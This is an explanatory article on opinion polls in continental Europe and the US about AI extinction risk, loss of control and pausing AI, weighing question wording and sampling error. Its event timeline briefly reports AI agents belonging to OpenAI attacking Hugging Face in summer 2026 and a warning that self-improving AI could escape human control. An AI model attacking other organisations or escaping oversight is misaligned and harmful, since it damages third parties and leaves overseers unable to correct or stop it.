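# European polling on catastrophic AI risk, superintelligence and slowing AI development

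## What do polls on catastrophic AI risk ask, and who runs them in Europe?

Polls on catastrophic AI risk ask whether people think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Most are American. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that the overwhelming majority set out to measure the views of US adults. Continental Europe (here, European countries other than the United Kingdom and Ireland) has only a few multi-country commercial surveys, some media polls and occasional polls from campaign groups.

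British figures are easier to find, but they are a poor guide to opinion on the continent. In August 2025, the London-based polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that Britons' views of AI were closer to those of Americans, Canadians and Australians than to those of Danes, Germans, Italians, Spaniards and the French.

### The terms

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Catastrophic risk includes extinction, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control need not kill anybody. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term describes a level of ability, so a respondent can both expect superintelligence and welcome it.

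The policy terms differ just as much. A slowdown means that more capable AI still arrives, but later. A pause temporarily halts the development of more capable AI. A ban forbids developing AI, or one kind of AI such as superintelligence, with no fixed end date.

Respondents distinguish between different AI risks and between different policies. In one US poll reported by Android Central, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI and 53% that AI would destroy humanity, so at least a tenth expected the first but not the second. On policy, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 48% of Americans told Politico the same month that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development outright.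 This does not contradict the CBS finding, because pausing development is different from slowing it.

### How the subject reached the news

These are the events that pollsters and respondents have most often had in view:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it.
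- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
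- Summer 2026: AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made fears about loss of control look less remote, in the judgement of Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*.
- 8 September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape meaningful human control.
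- 12 September 2026: newspapers reported an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling on the leading companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. Donald Trump rejected new guardrails, and Chinese officials described the plan as an attempt to contain China.

Politico ran its poll in September 2026 and published American results on the 16th. Many of its respondents had therefore probably just read about Coxon or Amodei. YouGov's nine-country survey predates everything on the list from October 2025 onward. Any comparison between the two has to account for this difference in timing as well as the differences in wording.

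### Three ways of asking

A direct rating question takes one named risk and asks how large or how likely it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The answer scale matters as much as the question. YouGov offered degrees of concern, such as "very" and "somewhat". Politico asked about chances, on a scale from little or no risk, through "moderate", to "almost certain", and its headline figure combined everyone who answered "moderate" or higher. Somebody who picks "moderate" for lack of a firm view therefore counts the same as somebody who picks "almost certain". The French technology site Clubic reported the Politico poll under the headline *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026), which describes an at least moderate risk as a "real" one.

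In a list question, people pick a few items from a set. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, respondents chose up to three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction. The list included "Robots / artificial intelligence", nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and the bees dying out, among others. The answers give only a rank order. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity, but thinks three other things are more likely, does not add to the AI figure.

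A trade-off question makes people give up one thing for another. English, Posthofen and colleagues, writing for YouGov, report one on regulation. Respondents chose whether effective government rules, "even if this slows down the development of AI", mattered more to them than the freedom to develop new technology, even if that means a less regulated industry. Choosing the first answer shows support for regulation and a willingness to accept a slowdown. It doesn't show a desire for one, because someone who wants both effective rules and fast progress also has to choose it.

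Questions about a pause are usually simpler, asking whether people support or oppose it. In April 2023, YouGov tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning 1,000 Americans to one of three versions. One asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, another first described the open letter and the concerns it raised, and the last added what critics of the letter had said. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That is reasonable, but only about 330 people saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of five or six points. A larger YouGov poll, soon after the letter appeared, had found 69% support with the wording that described it. Support under the same wording therefore differed by eight points within weeks, twice the largest gap between the three versions. Timing may not fully explain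 the difference, because the earlier poll also opened with a question on AI overtaking human intelligence.

### Who answers, and how far to trust the decimals

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because a computer dials telephone numbers at random. An online quota sample draws on volunteers who have joined an internet panel. The pollster invites enough of them to match the population on age, sex, region and similar traits, then weights the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. Quota samples are cheap and quick, and they dominate. Dreksler and colleagues found that 91% of the studies with a known method ran online. Of the studies whose sampling they could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% recruited online with neither. Most studies in their database are academic, so the 43% figure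 probably overstates how often commercial pollsters, who routinely use quotas, do without them.

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth purely because the pollster reached these 1,000 people and not another 1,000. For a share near 50%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points either way. Near the ends of the scale it shrinks: for an answer that 13% choose, it is about 2 points. When two countries each have 1,000 respondents, both figures wobble, and the margin on the difference between them is

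$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 3.1^2} \approx 4.4$$

points. If 40% in one country and 43% in another call AI an extinction threat, the poll has not shown that the countries differ. A six-country poll also contains fifteen possible pairs. Even if all six publics held identical views, one gap of more than 4.4 points somewhere among the fifteen would be no great surprise.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. Volunteers on a panel have no known chance of being in the sample, so for them the formula estimates only one source of error, and perhaps not the biggest. Weighting adds further uncertainty. *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters, reports a margin of 4.7 points, while the formula gives 3.1. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have the same 4.7-point margin. YouGov stated a margin of roughly 3 points for its April 2023 poll of 1,000 panellists.

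A more serious concern is that people who join internet panels may think differently about AI from people of the same age, sex and region who don't. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that 52% of Greeks who go online less often were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 20% of those online almost constantly. A panel with too many people who are constantly online would therefore understate Greeks' concern. On extinction, a panel with too many frequent AI users could overstate concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The formula doesn't show the direction of the error, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

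### Who pays

Some pollsters run these surveys on their own account, as YouGov did for the work of English and colleagues, which covers almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. YouGov gains publicity for its panel and has no obvious stake in the answers. Other polls come from media organisations. The main example is Politico's, which the research firm Public First carried out in six Western countries, including France, Germany and Spain. Editors want striking numbers, which is a reason to check the full answer scale behind any headline.

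Campaign groups also commission polls on their own issues. *AI Principles* appears to be one of these, from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. Such polls can use the same panels and weights as any other, but the sponsor influences them by choosing the questions, their order and which answers to publish.

Question order can affect answers, but that is not always a reason to discount a poll. YouGov's first 2023 poll asked about extinction straight after a question that quoted the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics said this would frighten people into expressing concern. YouGov then repeated the poll with the pause question at the end and AI listed among eight other possible causes of extinction. Concern was 46% both times.

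Companies with a commercial interest in AI also pay for polls. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 21 countries, eight of them European, for Google in autumn 2025. In one question, respondents weighed what Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises as "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" against "protecting industries through regulation". The alternative to regulation here was progress in science and medicine, whereas in YouGov's question it was an industry left freer to develop. The two questions would probably produce different majorities even in the same country at the same time.

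### Which countries

The multi-country surveys repeatedly cover the same large countries. The table sorts the countries of continental Europe by the question closest to catastrophic risk that people there have been asked in such a survey.

| Countries | Closest question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Spain | Direct rating of the risk that AI destroys humanity, plus a list question on extinction | Loupia (Politico poll); YouGov |
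| Denmark, Italy | List question on causes of extinction | YouGov |
| Netherlands, Poland, Romania | Trade-off between regulation and free development | English and colleagues |
| Finland, Norway, Sweden | Support for an independent authority over generative AI | Sacchi and Buzzelli |
| Greece, Hungary | More concerned or more excited about AI | Poushter and colleagues |
| Belgium, Switzerland | Excitement and nervousness about AI products | Stanford HAI |
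| Austria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | Trust in AI and its use at work | Stanford HAI |

Even the 47-country survey used for the last row, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG, leaves out Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta. Newer surveys have not expanded coverage much. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) uses a nine-country survey whose continental European countries include Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary. In June 2026 Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, Germany and Poland (GZERO Media, 2026), about their worries for the next five years.

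Germany is the best-documented country. From 2020 to 2024, the MeMo:KI research project interviewed about 1,000 Germans each month on topics including where AI should be used and how its risks compare with its benefits. Extinction is not among the topics Dreksler and colleagues describe. Pew's spring 2025 survey didn't ask about extinction either, though its sampling was about as good as it gets, with telephone interviews of nationally representative samples in nine continental countries. It asked about awareness, concern and trust in regulators, while the questions on extinction went to online panels.

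Eurobarometer, the European Commission's long-running survey series, would be the natural way to fill the gaps because it covers every EU member state. Dreksler and colleagues list Commission surveys touching on AI from 2017, 2019 and 2020. Those three predate the 2023 letter, so they are unlikely to include a question about pausing AI, though later surveys might. It is unconfirmed whether any Eurobarometer survey has included a question about extinction, loss of control or a pause, and checking would require reading each questionnaire. A single question on one of these topics would give some twenty member states their first comparable figure.

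## How many Europeans say AI could destroy humanity when asked directly?

In a September 2026 Public First survey for Politico, 62.3% of French adults said that advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The share was clearly lower in Germany and Spain, though still above half. The survey is the main source on how people in continental Europe answer direct questions about extinction risk.

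### How Public First asked

Public First surveyed people online in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States from 13 to 15 September. The sample included 2,094 adults in France and more than 2,000 in each of the other countries, according to Levy (2026), *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel*. The survey began the day after newspapers reported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. GZERO Media notes that the firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group.

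Press reports paraphrase the question. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), people rated the risk of advanced AI "eventually destroying humanity". If the questionnaire said "eventually", it set no deadline, so people thinking of the next decade or the next three centuries could give the same answer. "Destroying humanity" is also broader than extinction. Some respondents may have pictured the collapse of civilisation, or a world in which people survive but machines run everything.

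The possible answers were no risk, very low, moderate, significant and almost certain. This scale mixes probability with size of risk, since "almost certain" describes a probability while "moderate" and "significant" describe how large a risk is. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) reports that two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10% that same week. A respondent who believed them could reasonably have called the risk small (because it probably won't happen), moderate, or significant (because a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying is enormous). The results therefore can't be converted into the probabilities that respondents had in mind.

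### The results

The table combines French figures from Levy, American figures from The Express Tribune and Landymore, and six-country figures from *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, which cites Politico.

| | Almost certain | Significant | Moderate | At least moderate | Very low or no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
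| France | 12.2% | 23.5% | 26.6% | 62.3% | 6.3% said no risk |
| United States | 17% | 20% | 26% | 63% | 22% |
| All six countries | 12% on average | – | 25.8% on average | 55% to 65% | 22% to 33% |

The French and American totals are practically the same, though headlines can hide this. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact American figure, but Landymore and The Express Tribune both round it up to about two-thirds, while Loupia describes the French figure as more than six in ten.

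Vesti.az gives country results only as ranges, in this case 55% to 65%. The 55% must belong to Germany or Spain, because Loupia reports that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to see at least a moderate risk. The 65% should belong to the United Kingdom or Canada, because France and the United States both fall below it. Both figures may well be rounded, since Vesti.az reports other ranges from the survey to one decimal place.

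Without the "moderate" answers, the French figure falls to 35.7% and the American one to 37%. If the "moderate" share in the other countries was close to the six-country average, the share who see a significant risk or worse ranges from a little under 30% to a little under 40% across the six countries. Most people in each country therefore see at least a moderate risk, but those who see a significant risk or worse are probably a minority in all six.

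Americans were more likely to answer "almost certain": 17% did, compared with 12.2% of the French and an average of 12% across the six countries. The other four countries must therefore average about 11%. Fewer Americans than French people answered "significant", which offsets the higher American share of "almost certain" answers.

### Those who see no risk, and those who don't know

Few people rule out the danger. In France 6.3% did, and Sputnik reports 7% for the United States. Sputnik also reports that another 15% of Americans saw a small risk, which brings the total to the 22% in Landymore's account. About 15% of Americans therefore gave no rating.

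In France, 37.7% of the sample did not choose "moderate" or higher. In every country, between 22% and 33% of people chose "very low" or "no risk", so between 5% and 16% of the French sample gave no rating. In the country with the smallest share choosing "moderate" or higher, 45% did not, so at least 12% gave no rating. That smaller share may partly reflect uncertainty as well as confidence that AI is safe.

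Undecided respondents also make it harder to compare France with the United States. Among Americans who gave a rating, 74% chose "moderate" or higher. The equivalent French figure could be anywhere from 65% to 74%, depending on how many people had no view. So French people with an opinion may be noticeably less worried than Americans with one, even though the published totals are almost equal.

### Which differences between countries exceed sampling error?

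With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference between the French and American totals is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.623 \times 0.377}{2094} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{2064}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 points. The actual gap is 0.7 points, so the survey gives no reason to think that the two publics differ on this measure. A country with a similar sample would need a total of about 59% or lower to differ reliably from France.

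The lowest country is about 7 points below France, well over the 3-point threshold. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among the fifteen pairs of countries at about 5%, the threshold has to rise to about 4.4 points, which the gap also exceeds. Weighting raises the threshold further. Public First's stated margin for the American sample, 2.2 points according to The Express Tribune, is what the formula gives for 2,064 people chosen at random, so it seems to make no allowance for weighting. In the *AI Principles* poll of American voters, the stated margin was about one and a half times what the formula gives. If weighting widened Public First's margins by as much, the threshold for fifteen pairs would be nearly 7 points, and the gap would only just exceed it.

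So at least one of Germany and Spain differs from France by more than sampling error would explain, and Loupia's description suggests that both do. Germany and Spain are probably too close to rank. The survey can't reliably rank the United Kingdom, Canada, France and the United States either, since they seem to lie within a few points of one another.

The shares of Americans and French people who answered "almost certain" differ by almost 5 points, more than double the margin of error of about 2 points for that gap. The share who answered "significant" is 3.5 points lower among Americans, which exceeds the gap's margin of error of 2.5 points but would not if the same allowance were made for weighting.

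None of these calculations include errors from translation. A German questionnaire could translate "moderate" as *moderat* or *mäßig*, and *mäßig* also suggests something limited or unimpressive. A choice like that could explain a few points' difference between German and English answers, but not a difference between Americans and Britons, who both read the question in English.

### Age, sex and party

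Most published breakdowns of the destruction question cover Americans. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap is probably real, since its margin of error would be 5 to 6 points even if the sample had only 600 voters in each group. Vesti.az reports Politico's view that political preference makes little difference to how people see AI risk. Ten points is a small gap for American politics, but it is as large as the gap between the most and least worried of the six countries.

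Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give the most extreme answer, that the destruction of humanity is almost certain, so the gap between them must come from the "moderate" and "significant" answers.

For France, Levy gives splits by age, sex or vote on other questions, such as whether to pause AI and whether France can let itself fall behind, but not on the risk of destruction. Those splits are not a good substitute, because people who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about what to do. Among American voters, for example, Harris and Trump supporters differed by 10 points on the risk and 14 on a pause.

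### Are people repeating what they heard, or afraid of what they don't know?

Public First's results could simply reflect a week of alarming news. Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn about the technology believe what they say, which gives some evidence on this. In France, 49.2% thought the warnings were sincere and 25.4% saw them as a marketing ploy, a share that rose to 34.2% among people aged 25 to 34. The American answers were almost the same, at about half and 26%.

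In France, 62.3% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but only 49.2% thought the warnings were sincere. At least 13% of the sample therefore saw such a risk without calling the warnings sincere, so trust in company insiders can't fully explain their answers. The news may still have influenced them, since it can make a danger vivid even to people who distrust those giving the warnings. Asking the same question again in a quieter news month would be a better test.

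Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology American think tank, sees the results as an ordinary technology panic, in which fear outweighs experience for now. Levy's figures on AI use give this view some support. In every country except Spain, at least a third of adults use AI rarely or never, and Spain is one of the two countries where concern is clearly lower. In France, 22% never use it and another 14.2% use it less than a few times a month.

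But Germany is just as clearly below France, and at least a third of Germans rarely or never use AI. Younger French adults don't fit Chilson's account well either. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet they support a pause more than any other age group. In YouGov's 2023 poll of Americans, frequent users were more worried about extinction than less frequent users. Only the Spanish results support Chilson's explanation, though six countries are too few to settle the matter, and none of this shows how a person's fears change with experience.

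So many respondents never use AI that the survey panel is unlikely to have attracted mostly AI enthusiasts.

### How much depends on the wording

American polls show how much the European figures might change with a different question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by the American magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, less than half the 63% who told Public First in September that there was at least a moderate risk. News between the two polls and the restriction to registered voters may explain part of the gap. But excluding those who answered "moderate" lowers the September figure to 37%, much closer to 27%.

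Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of poll questions on AI, shows a similar pattern. It groups the questions by meaning. Agreement is 54% in the group on concern about extinction from AI and 28.2% in the group on how people perceive the risk itself. People can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, especially one as severe as extinction.

These gaps are roughly three times the 10-point difference between the highest and lowest of the six countries Public First polled. A French or German poll that asked whether extinction was "likely" could easily produce a figure near 30% without contradicting the 62.3%.

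### Other direct questions in Europe

Public First's survey did not include Italy, the Netherlands, Poland or any Nordic country. The German and Spanish results are a poor guide to opinion there, since even France, which borders both countries, had different results. A national pollster in one of the omitted countries may have asked a direct question, but checking would require a search in each language.

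Few polls in any country ask directly whether AI could destroy humanity. In August 2025, Ready Research's collection held 1,785 questions from 50 countries. Its two groups on extinction contained eight of them, three from a single country and five from two countries. The true number is probably higher now, because questions with unusual wording could fall outside both groups and the collection predates the surge of interest in 2026.

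## Why do other polls put AI low among the causes of extinction?

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, only 9% to 16% picked robots or AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. Thirteen months later, majorities in France, Germany and Spain told Public First that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. These results can both be right, because Public First had people rate AI on its own rather than choose among causes. Polls of Americans also find far higher figures for AI when people rate it on its own than when they choose from a list.

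### The nine-country list question

YouGov reports the extinction results only as ranges across the nine countries, but its American tables, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), give more detail. Nuclear war ranked first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), a meteor or asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). AI ranked just ahead of an extreme volcano or tsunami (15%), a religious apocalypse (12%) and the bees dying out (11%).

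The share picking AI was no higher than the American 16% in any of the nine countries, including the five continental ones. Nuclear war led AI by at least 37 points in every country.

The 9% figure comes from one of the other eight countries. If that country's sample was about 1,000, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 7-point gap with the United States. But the country could be Canada or Australia as easily as Germany or Denmark, so the range doesn't show that continental Europeans as a group choose AI less often than English-speakers do.

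Britain has the longest record on this question. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked robots or AI, according to YouGov (2023). The share was about 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction. In August 2025 it was at most 16%, so two more years of news about AI had not raised it.

### Dutch and American answers without a list

Some researchers ask people to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, did this in Great Britain. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risks, did it in the United States and the Netherlands. The Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counted answers such as "robots" or "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

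Rethink Priorities reports that about 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents in a study by the Existential Risk Observatory named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory collected these answers in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. According to its *Paper Summary*, the study consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The study mainly tested whether news articles and videos about AI risk change people's minds, but respondents gave these answers before seeing any of them.

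The sample was only 500 people across both countries, so the margin of error on the difference between them is at least about 5 points, however the sample was divided. The Dutch lead of 4 points could therefore be due to chance.

The Observatory later found that 19% of respondents named AI in both the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to *Polls and surveys*, a page kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities also recruited Britons through Prolific, asked them almost the same question and weighted the 1,452 answers to match the adult population. Only 9% named AI. Differences in weighting, in how the answers were sorted and perhaps in timing produced the 10-point gap. The Observatory used the same method in the Netherlands, so its Dutch figure could be just as far off.

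Seeing AI on a list seems to make people more likely to choose it. In Britain, 9% named it unprompted in 2024, while 17% picked it from YouGov's list in 2023. By contrast, more people named climate change unprompted (58%) than picked it from the list (38%). Rethink Priorities suggests the difference for AI may arise because the idea doesn't occur to people until they see it, or because they think of it but feel silly writing it down.

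An American survey by the same organisation, Rethink Priorities, provides a rough check on whether embarrassment makes people understate the risk. In April 2023, it asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction and what share of the population they thought would call it at least moderately likely. People who hide an unfashionable view may still attribute it to others. 9% said extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, while the median guess for the population was 13% and the average was 18%. The gap could reflect a little self-censorship, although people may simply overestimate how worried others are.

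### How one person can give both answers

Suppose a woman in Lyon thinks that, over the coming century, nuclear war has a 25% chance of ending humanity, climate change 20%, a pandemic 18% and AI 15%. When Public First asks her about AI alone, she answers "moderate" and joins the 62.3%, because a 15% chance of everybody dying seems serious but far from certain. When YouGov then shows her its list, she picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic but not AI, even though she still puts the risk from AI at 15%.

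Conversely, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely from any cause, but slightly more likely from AI than from the others, could pick AI from the list and still tell Public First that the risk is very low.

The 15% in the example is realistic, at least for Americans. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was roughly 15%, although the most common answer was only about 1%.

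If opinion did not change between the French results, at least 46 of every 100 adults must see a moderate or larger risk from AI and yet leave it off the list. That is about three-quarters of those who see such a risk. Such a large share is plausible because people worry about many causes of extinction at once. In April 2023, YouGov had Americans rate nine causes separately. Adding up the shares who were at least somewhat concerned about each one gives an average of 4.2 causes per person, or about five among people with any such concern, which is more than the three places on the French list.

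The Dutch and American open-question study contains more direct evidence, because the same 500 people also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate before seeing any news item was 13.5%. At most about 11% of them had named AI among their three events. If everyone else had answered zero, the average could not have exceeded about 11%, so some of those who left AI out must have given it a chance above zero.

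The limit of three choices is only part of the explanation. In YouGov's American survey of August 2025, respondents who picked any cause picked 2.3 on average, so at least a third of them chose fewer than three. Some may have taken "most likely" strictly and ticked only nuclear war, and others probably just moved on to the next question. Respondents who left AI out therefore did not necessarily fear three other causes more.

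The party figures suggest that competition from other causes still matters. When Public First asked Americans about AI alone, Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk. On YouGov's list, they were no more likely to pick AI (14%, against 18% of Trump voters, a difference within sampling error). But 60% of Harris voters picked climate change, compared with 12% of Trump voters, and they picked more causes overall (an average of 2.5 out of a maximum of three, against 2.2). In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often in the open question. Rethink Priorities similarly suggests that this is because fewer of them had used an answer on climate change.

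This makes list results hard to compare between countries. If Danes pick climate change more often than Americans do, fewer of them may have a choice left for AI, even if both groups fear it equally.

### The same gap within the United States

If Europeans were unusual in rating the risk high but ranking it low, Americans should give similar answers to both kinds of question. They don't. In April 2023 alone, American surveys produced figures from 4% to 46%:

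| What Americans answered in April 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI named among three possible causes within 100 years, without a list | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
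| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI the single most likely cause, chosen from a list | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The samples differ in size and quality. YouGov surveyed 1,000 members of its own panel, Rethink Priorities weighted 2,444 Prolific volunteers to match the population, and the Observatory had 350 Prolific volunteers. But the three Rethink Priorities figures come from the same people in the same survey. At least 18% of that sample thought AI moderately likely to end humanity within 50 years but then chose something else as the most likely cause of extinction. That is more than four in five of those who thought it moderately likely.

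The low figures for AI seem to come much more from making people choose between threats than from AI looking less frightening once they have nuclear war and pandemics in mind. In YouGov's revised poll, people rated AI and eight other threats one at a time, and concern about AI stayed at 46%. When Rethink Priorities made people choose one cause, only 4% chose AI, which came behind nuclear war (42%), a pandemic (8%), climate change and an asteroid impact.

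Time limits also have a large effect. Rethink Priorities' figure rose from 9% to 22% when the period went from 10 years to 50. YouGov set no limit in 2023, and Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Public First's question apparently had no limit either, which would help to explain its high totals. But neither did YouGov's list question, so time limits can't explain why the European results are so far apart.

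The gap remained in the summer of the nine-country survey. In late June 2025, 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, according to YouGov (2025). In another YouGov poll less than seven weeks later, 16% picked AI from the list of causes. The polls used separate samples from YouGov's panel of adult citizens. Unless concern fell sharply in between, nearly two-thirds of those who were concerned would not have picked AI.

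The results from YouGov's list and Public First's rating question differ by 47 points in the United States. In France the gap is between 46 and 53 points, depending on where the French fall in YouGov's range, and in Germany and Spain it could be as small as 39. Americans therefore show much the same pattern as people in the three European countries, and nationality can explain only a small part of the gap.

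### How much may have changed in 13 months

Some of the gap may be a real rise in concern, because the news about AI was much more alarming by September 2026.

The share of Americans who name AI when the Existential Risk Observatory asks an open question about causes of extinction has more than doubled. It rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025, then to 34% in the latest survey, after what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. With about 300 people per survey, the margin of error on the last increase is 7 points, so the 10-point rise is probably real. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

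Answers to list questions can also change quickly. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. Many people seem to have added nuclear war without removing another cause, which they could do if they hadn't already used all their choices. AI could have gained in the same way in the summer of 2026.

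Even a large rise in the share picking AI from a list would leave most of the gap. If that share had grown by the same proportion as the open-question figure since April 2024, the American figure would have risen from 16% to about 36%. The French figure would be no higher, still about 26 points below the 62.3% who saw at least a moderate risk. This estimate is generous because it applies more than two years of growth to a 13-month interval.

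The 47-point gap in the American results can also be split by question and survey. Moving from the list question to the direct one in the summer of 2025 accounts for 27 points, with almost no time for opinion to change. The other 20 points are the difference between YouGov's 43% in June 2025 and Public First's 63% in September 2026. This difference combines a real change in opinion with a change in wording, from being concerned to seeing at least a moderate risk, and the two effects can't be separated using these surveys.

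### What each question is good for

Asking people to rate a danger directly shows how many rule it out and how many take it seriously when asked about it. It is a poor measure of how much they fear that danger in particular, because some people will say they are concerned about almost any cause of extinction a poll names. In YouGov's revised 2023 poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Before the poll named any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, and after it had named nine, 83% were concerned about at least one of them.

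Concern is also about the same when a poll asks about technology in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025. AI is only one technology, so many people may be expressing a general unease when they say they are concerned about AI. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. As Rethink Priorities notes, it can describe how likely people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. When the organisation asked about worry in daily life, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

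The list question shows priorities better because it makes respondents compare threats. It also doesn't depend on whether "moderate" sounds as serious in German as in English. But its percentages change with the other options on the list, and a low figure doesn't mean people want nothing done. In January 2022, only 16% of Britons picked the bees dying out as a likely cause of extinction, yet YouGov found that 72% wanted the government to prepare for it. The 9% to 16% for AI therefore doesn't measure how many Europeans would support precautions.

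Open questions measure what comes to mind unprompted, so they are useful for tracking public awareness over time. But the Existential Risk Observatory treats everyone who doesn't name AI as unaware of the risk. Readers of its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected that someone may know the argument about AI and still consider three other causes more likely. The Observatory replied that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. In YouGov's 2023 ratings, however, the average American was at least somewhat concerned about four causes, though concern on a rating scale may be shallow. The 11% of Dutch respondents who named AI in 2022 are therefore best treated as a minimum for awareness among the people surveyed.

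## Do Europeans fear losing control of AI, and what do they think of superintelligence?

Three-quarters of French people fear losing control of some AI systems, according to a survey from spring 2026. Comparable figures for the rest of continental Europe are hard to find. There is even less evidence on superintelligence. The clearest question comes from an American poll, and pollsters don't seem to have asked a similar one in continental Europe.

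### What French people told OpinionWay

OpinionWay carried out the French survey for CeSIA, an AI safety organisation that argues for stricter rules. CeSIA's article on the results, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, reports that 75% of respondents feared losing control of certain AI systems and 78% were worried that AI could help to design chemical or biological weapons, so at least 53% were worried about both.

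The article doesn't give the sample size, the interview dates, the exact questions or their order. It mentions a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026 as a future event, so OpinionWay must have finished interviewing by then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after that, and the September warnings that preceded Public First's survey came months later, so neither can explain the French worry about loss of control.

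The missing sample size is a minor problem, since even with only 500 respondents the margin of error on the 75% would be under 4 points. Question order could matter more. If OpinionWay asked about loss of control right after weapons, people who had just said they were worried about weapons may have been more inclined to say the same about loss of control.

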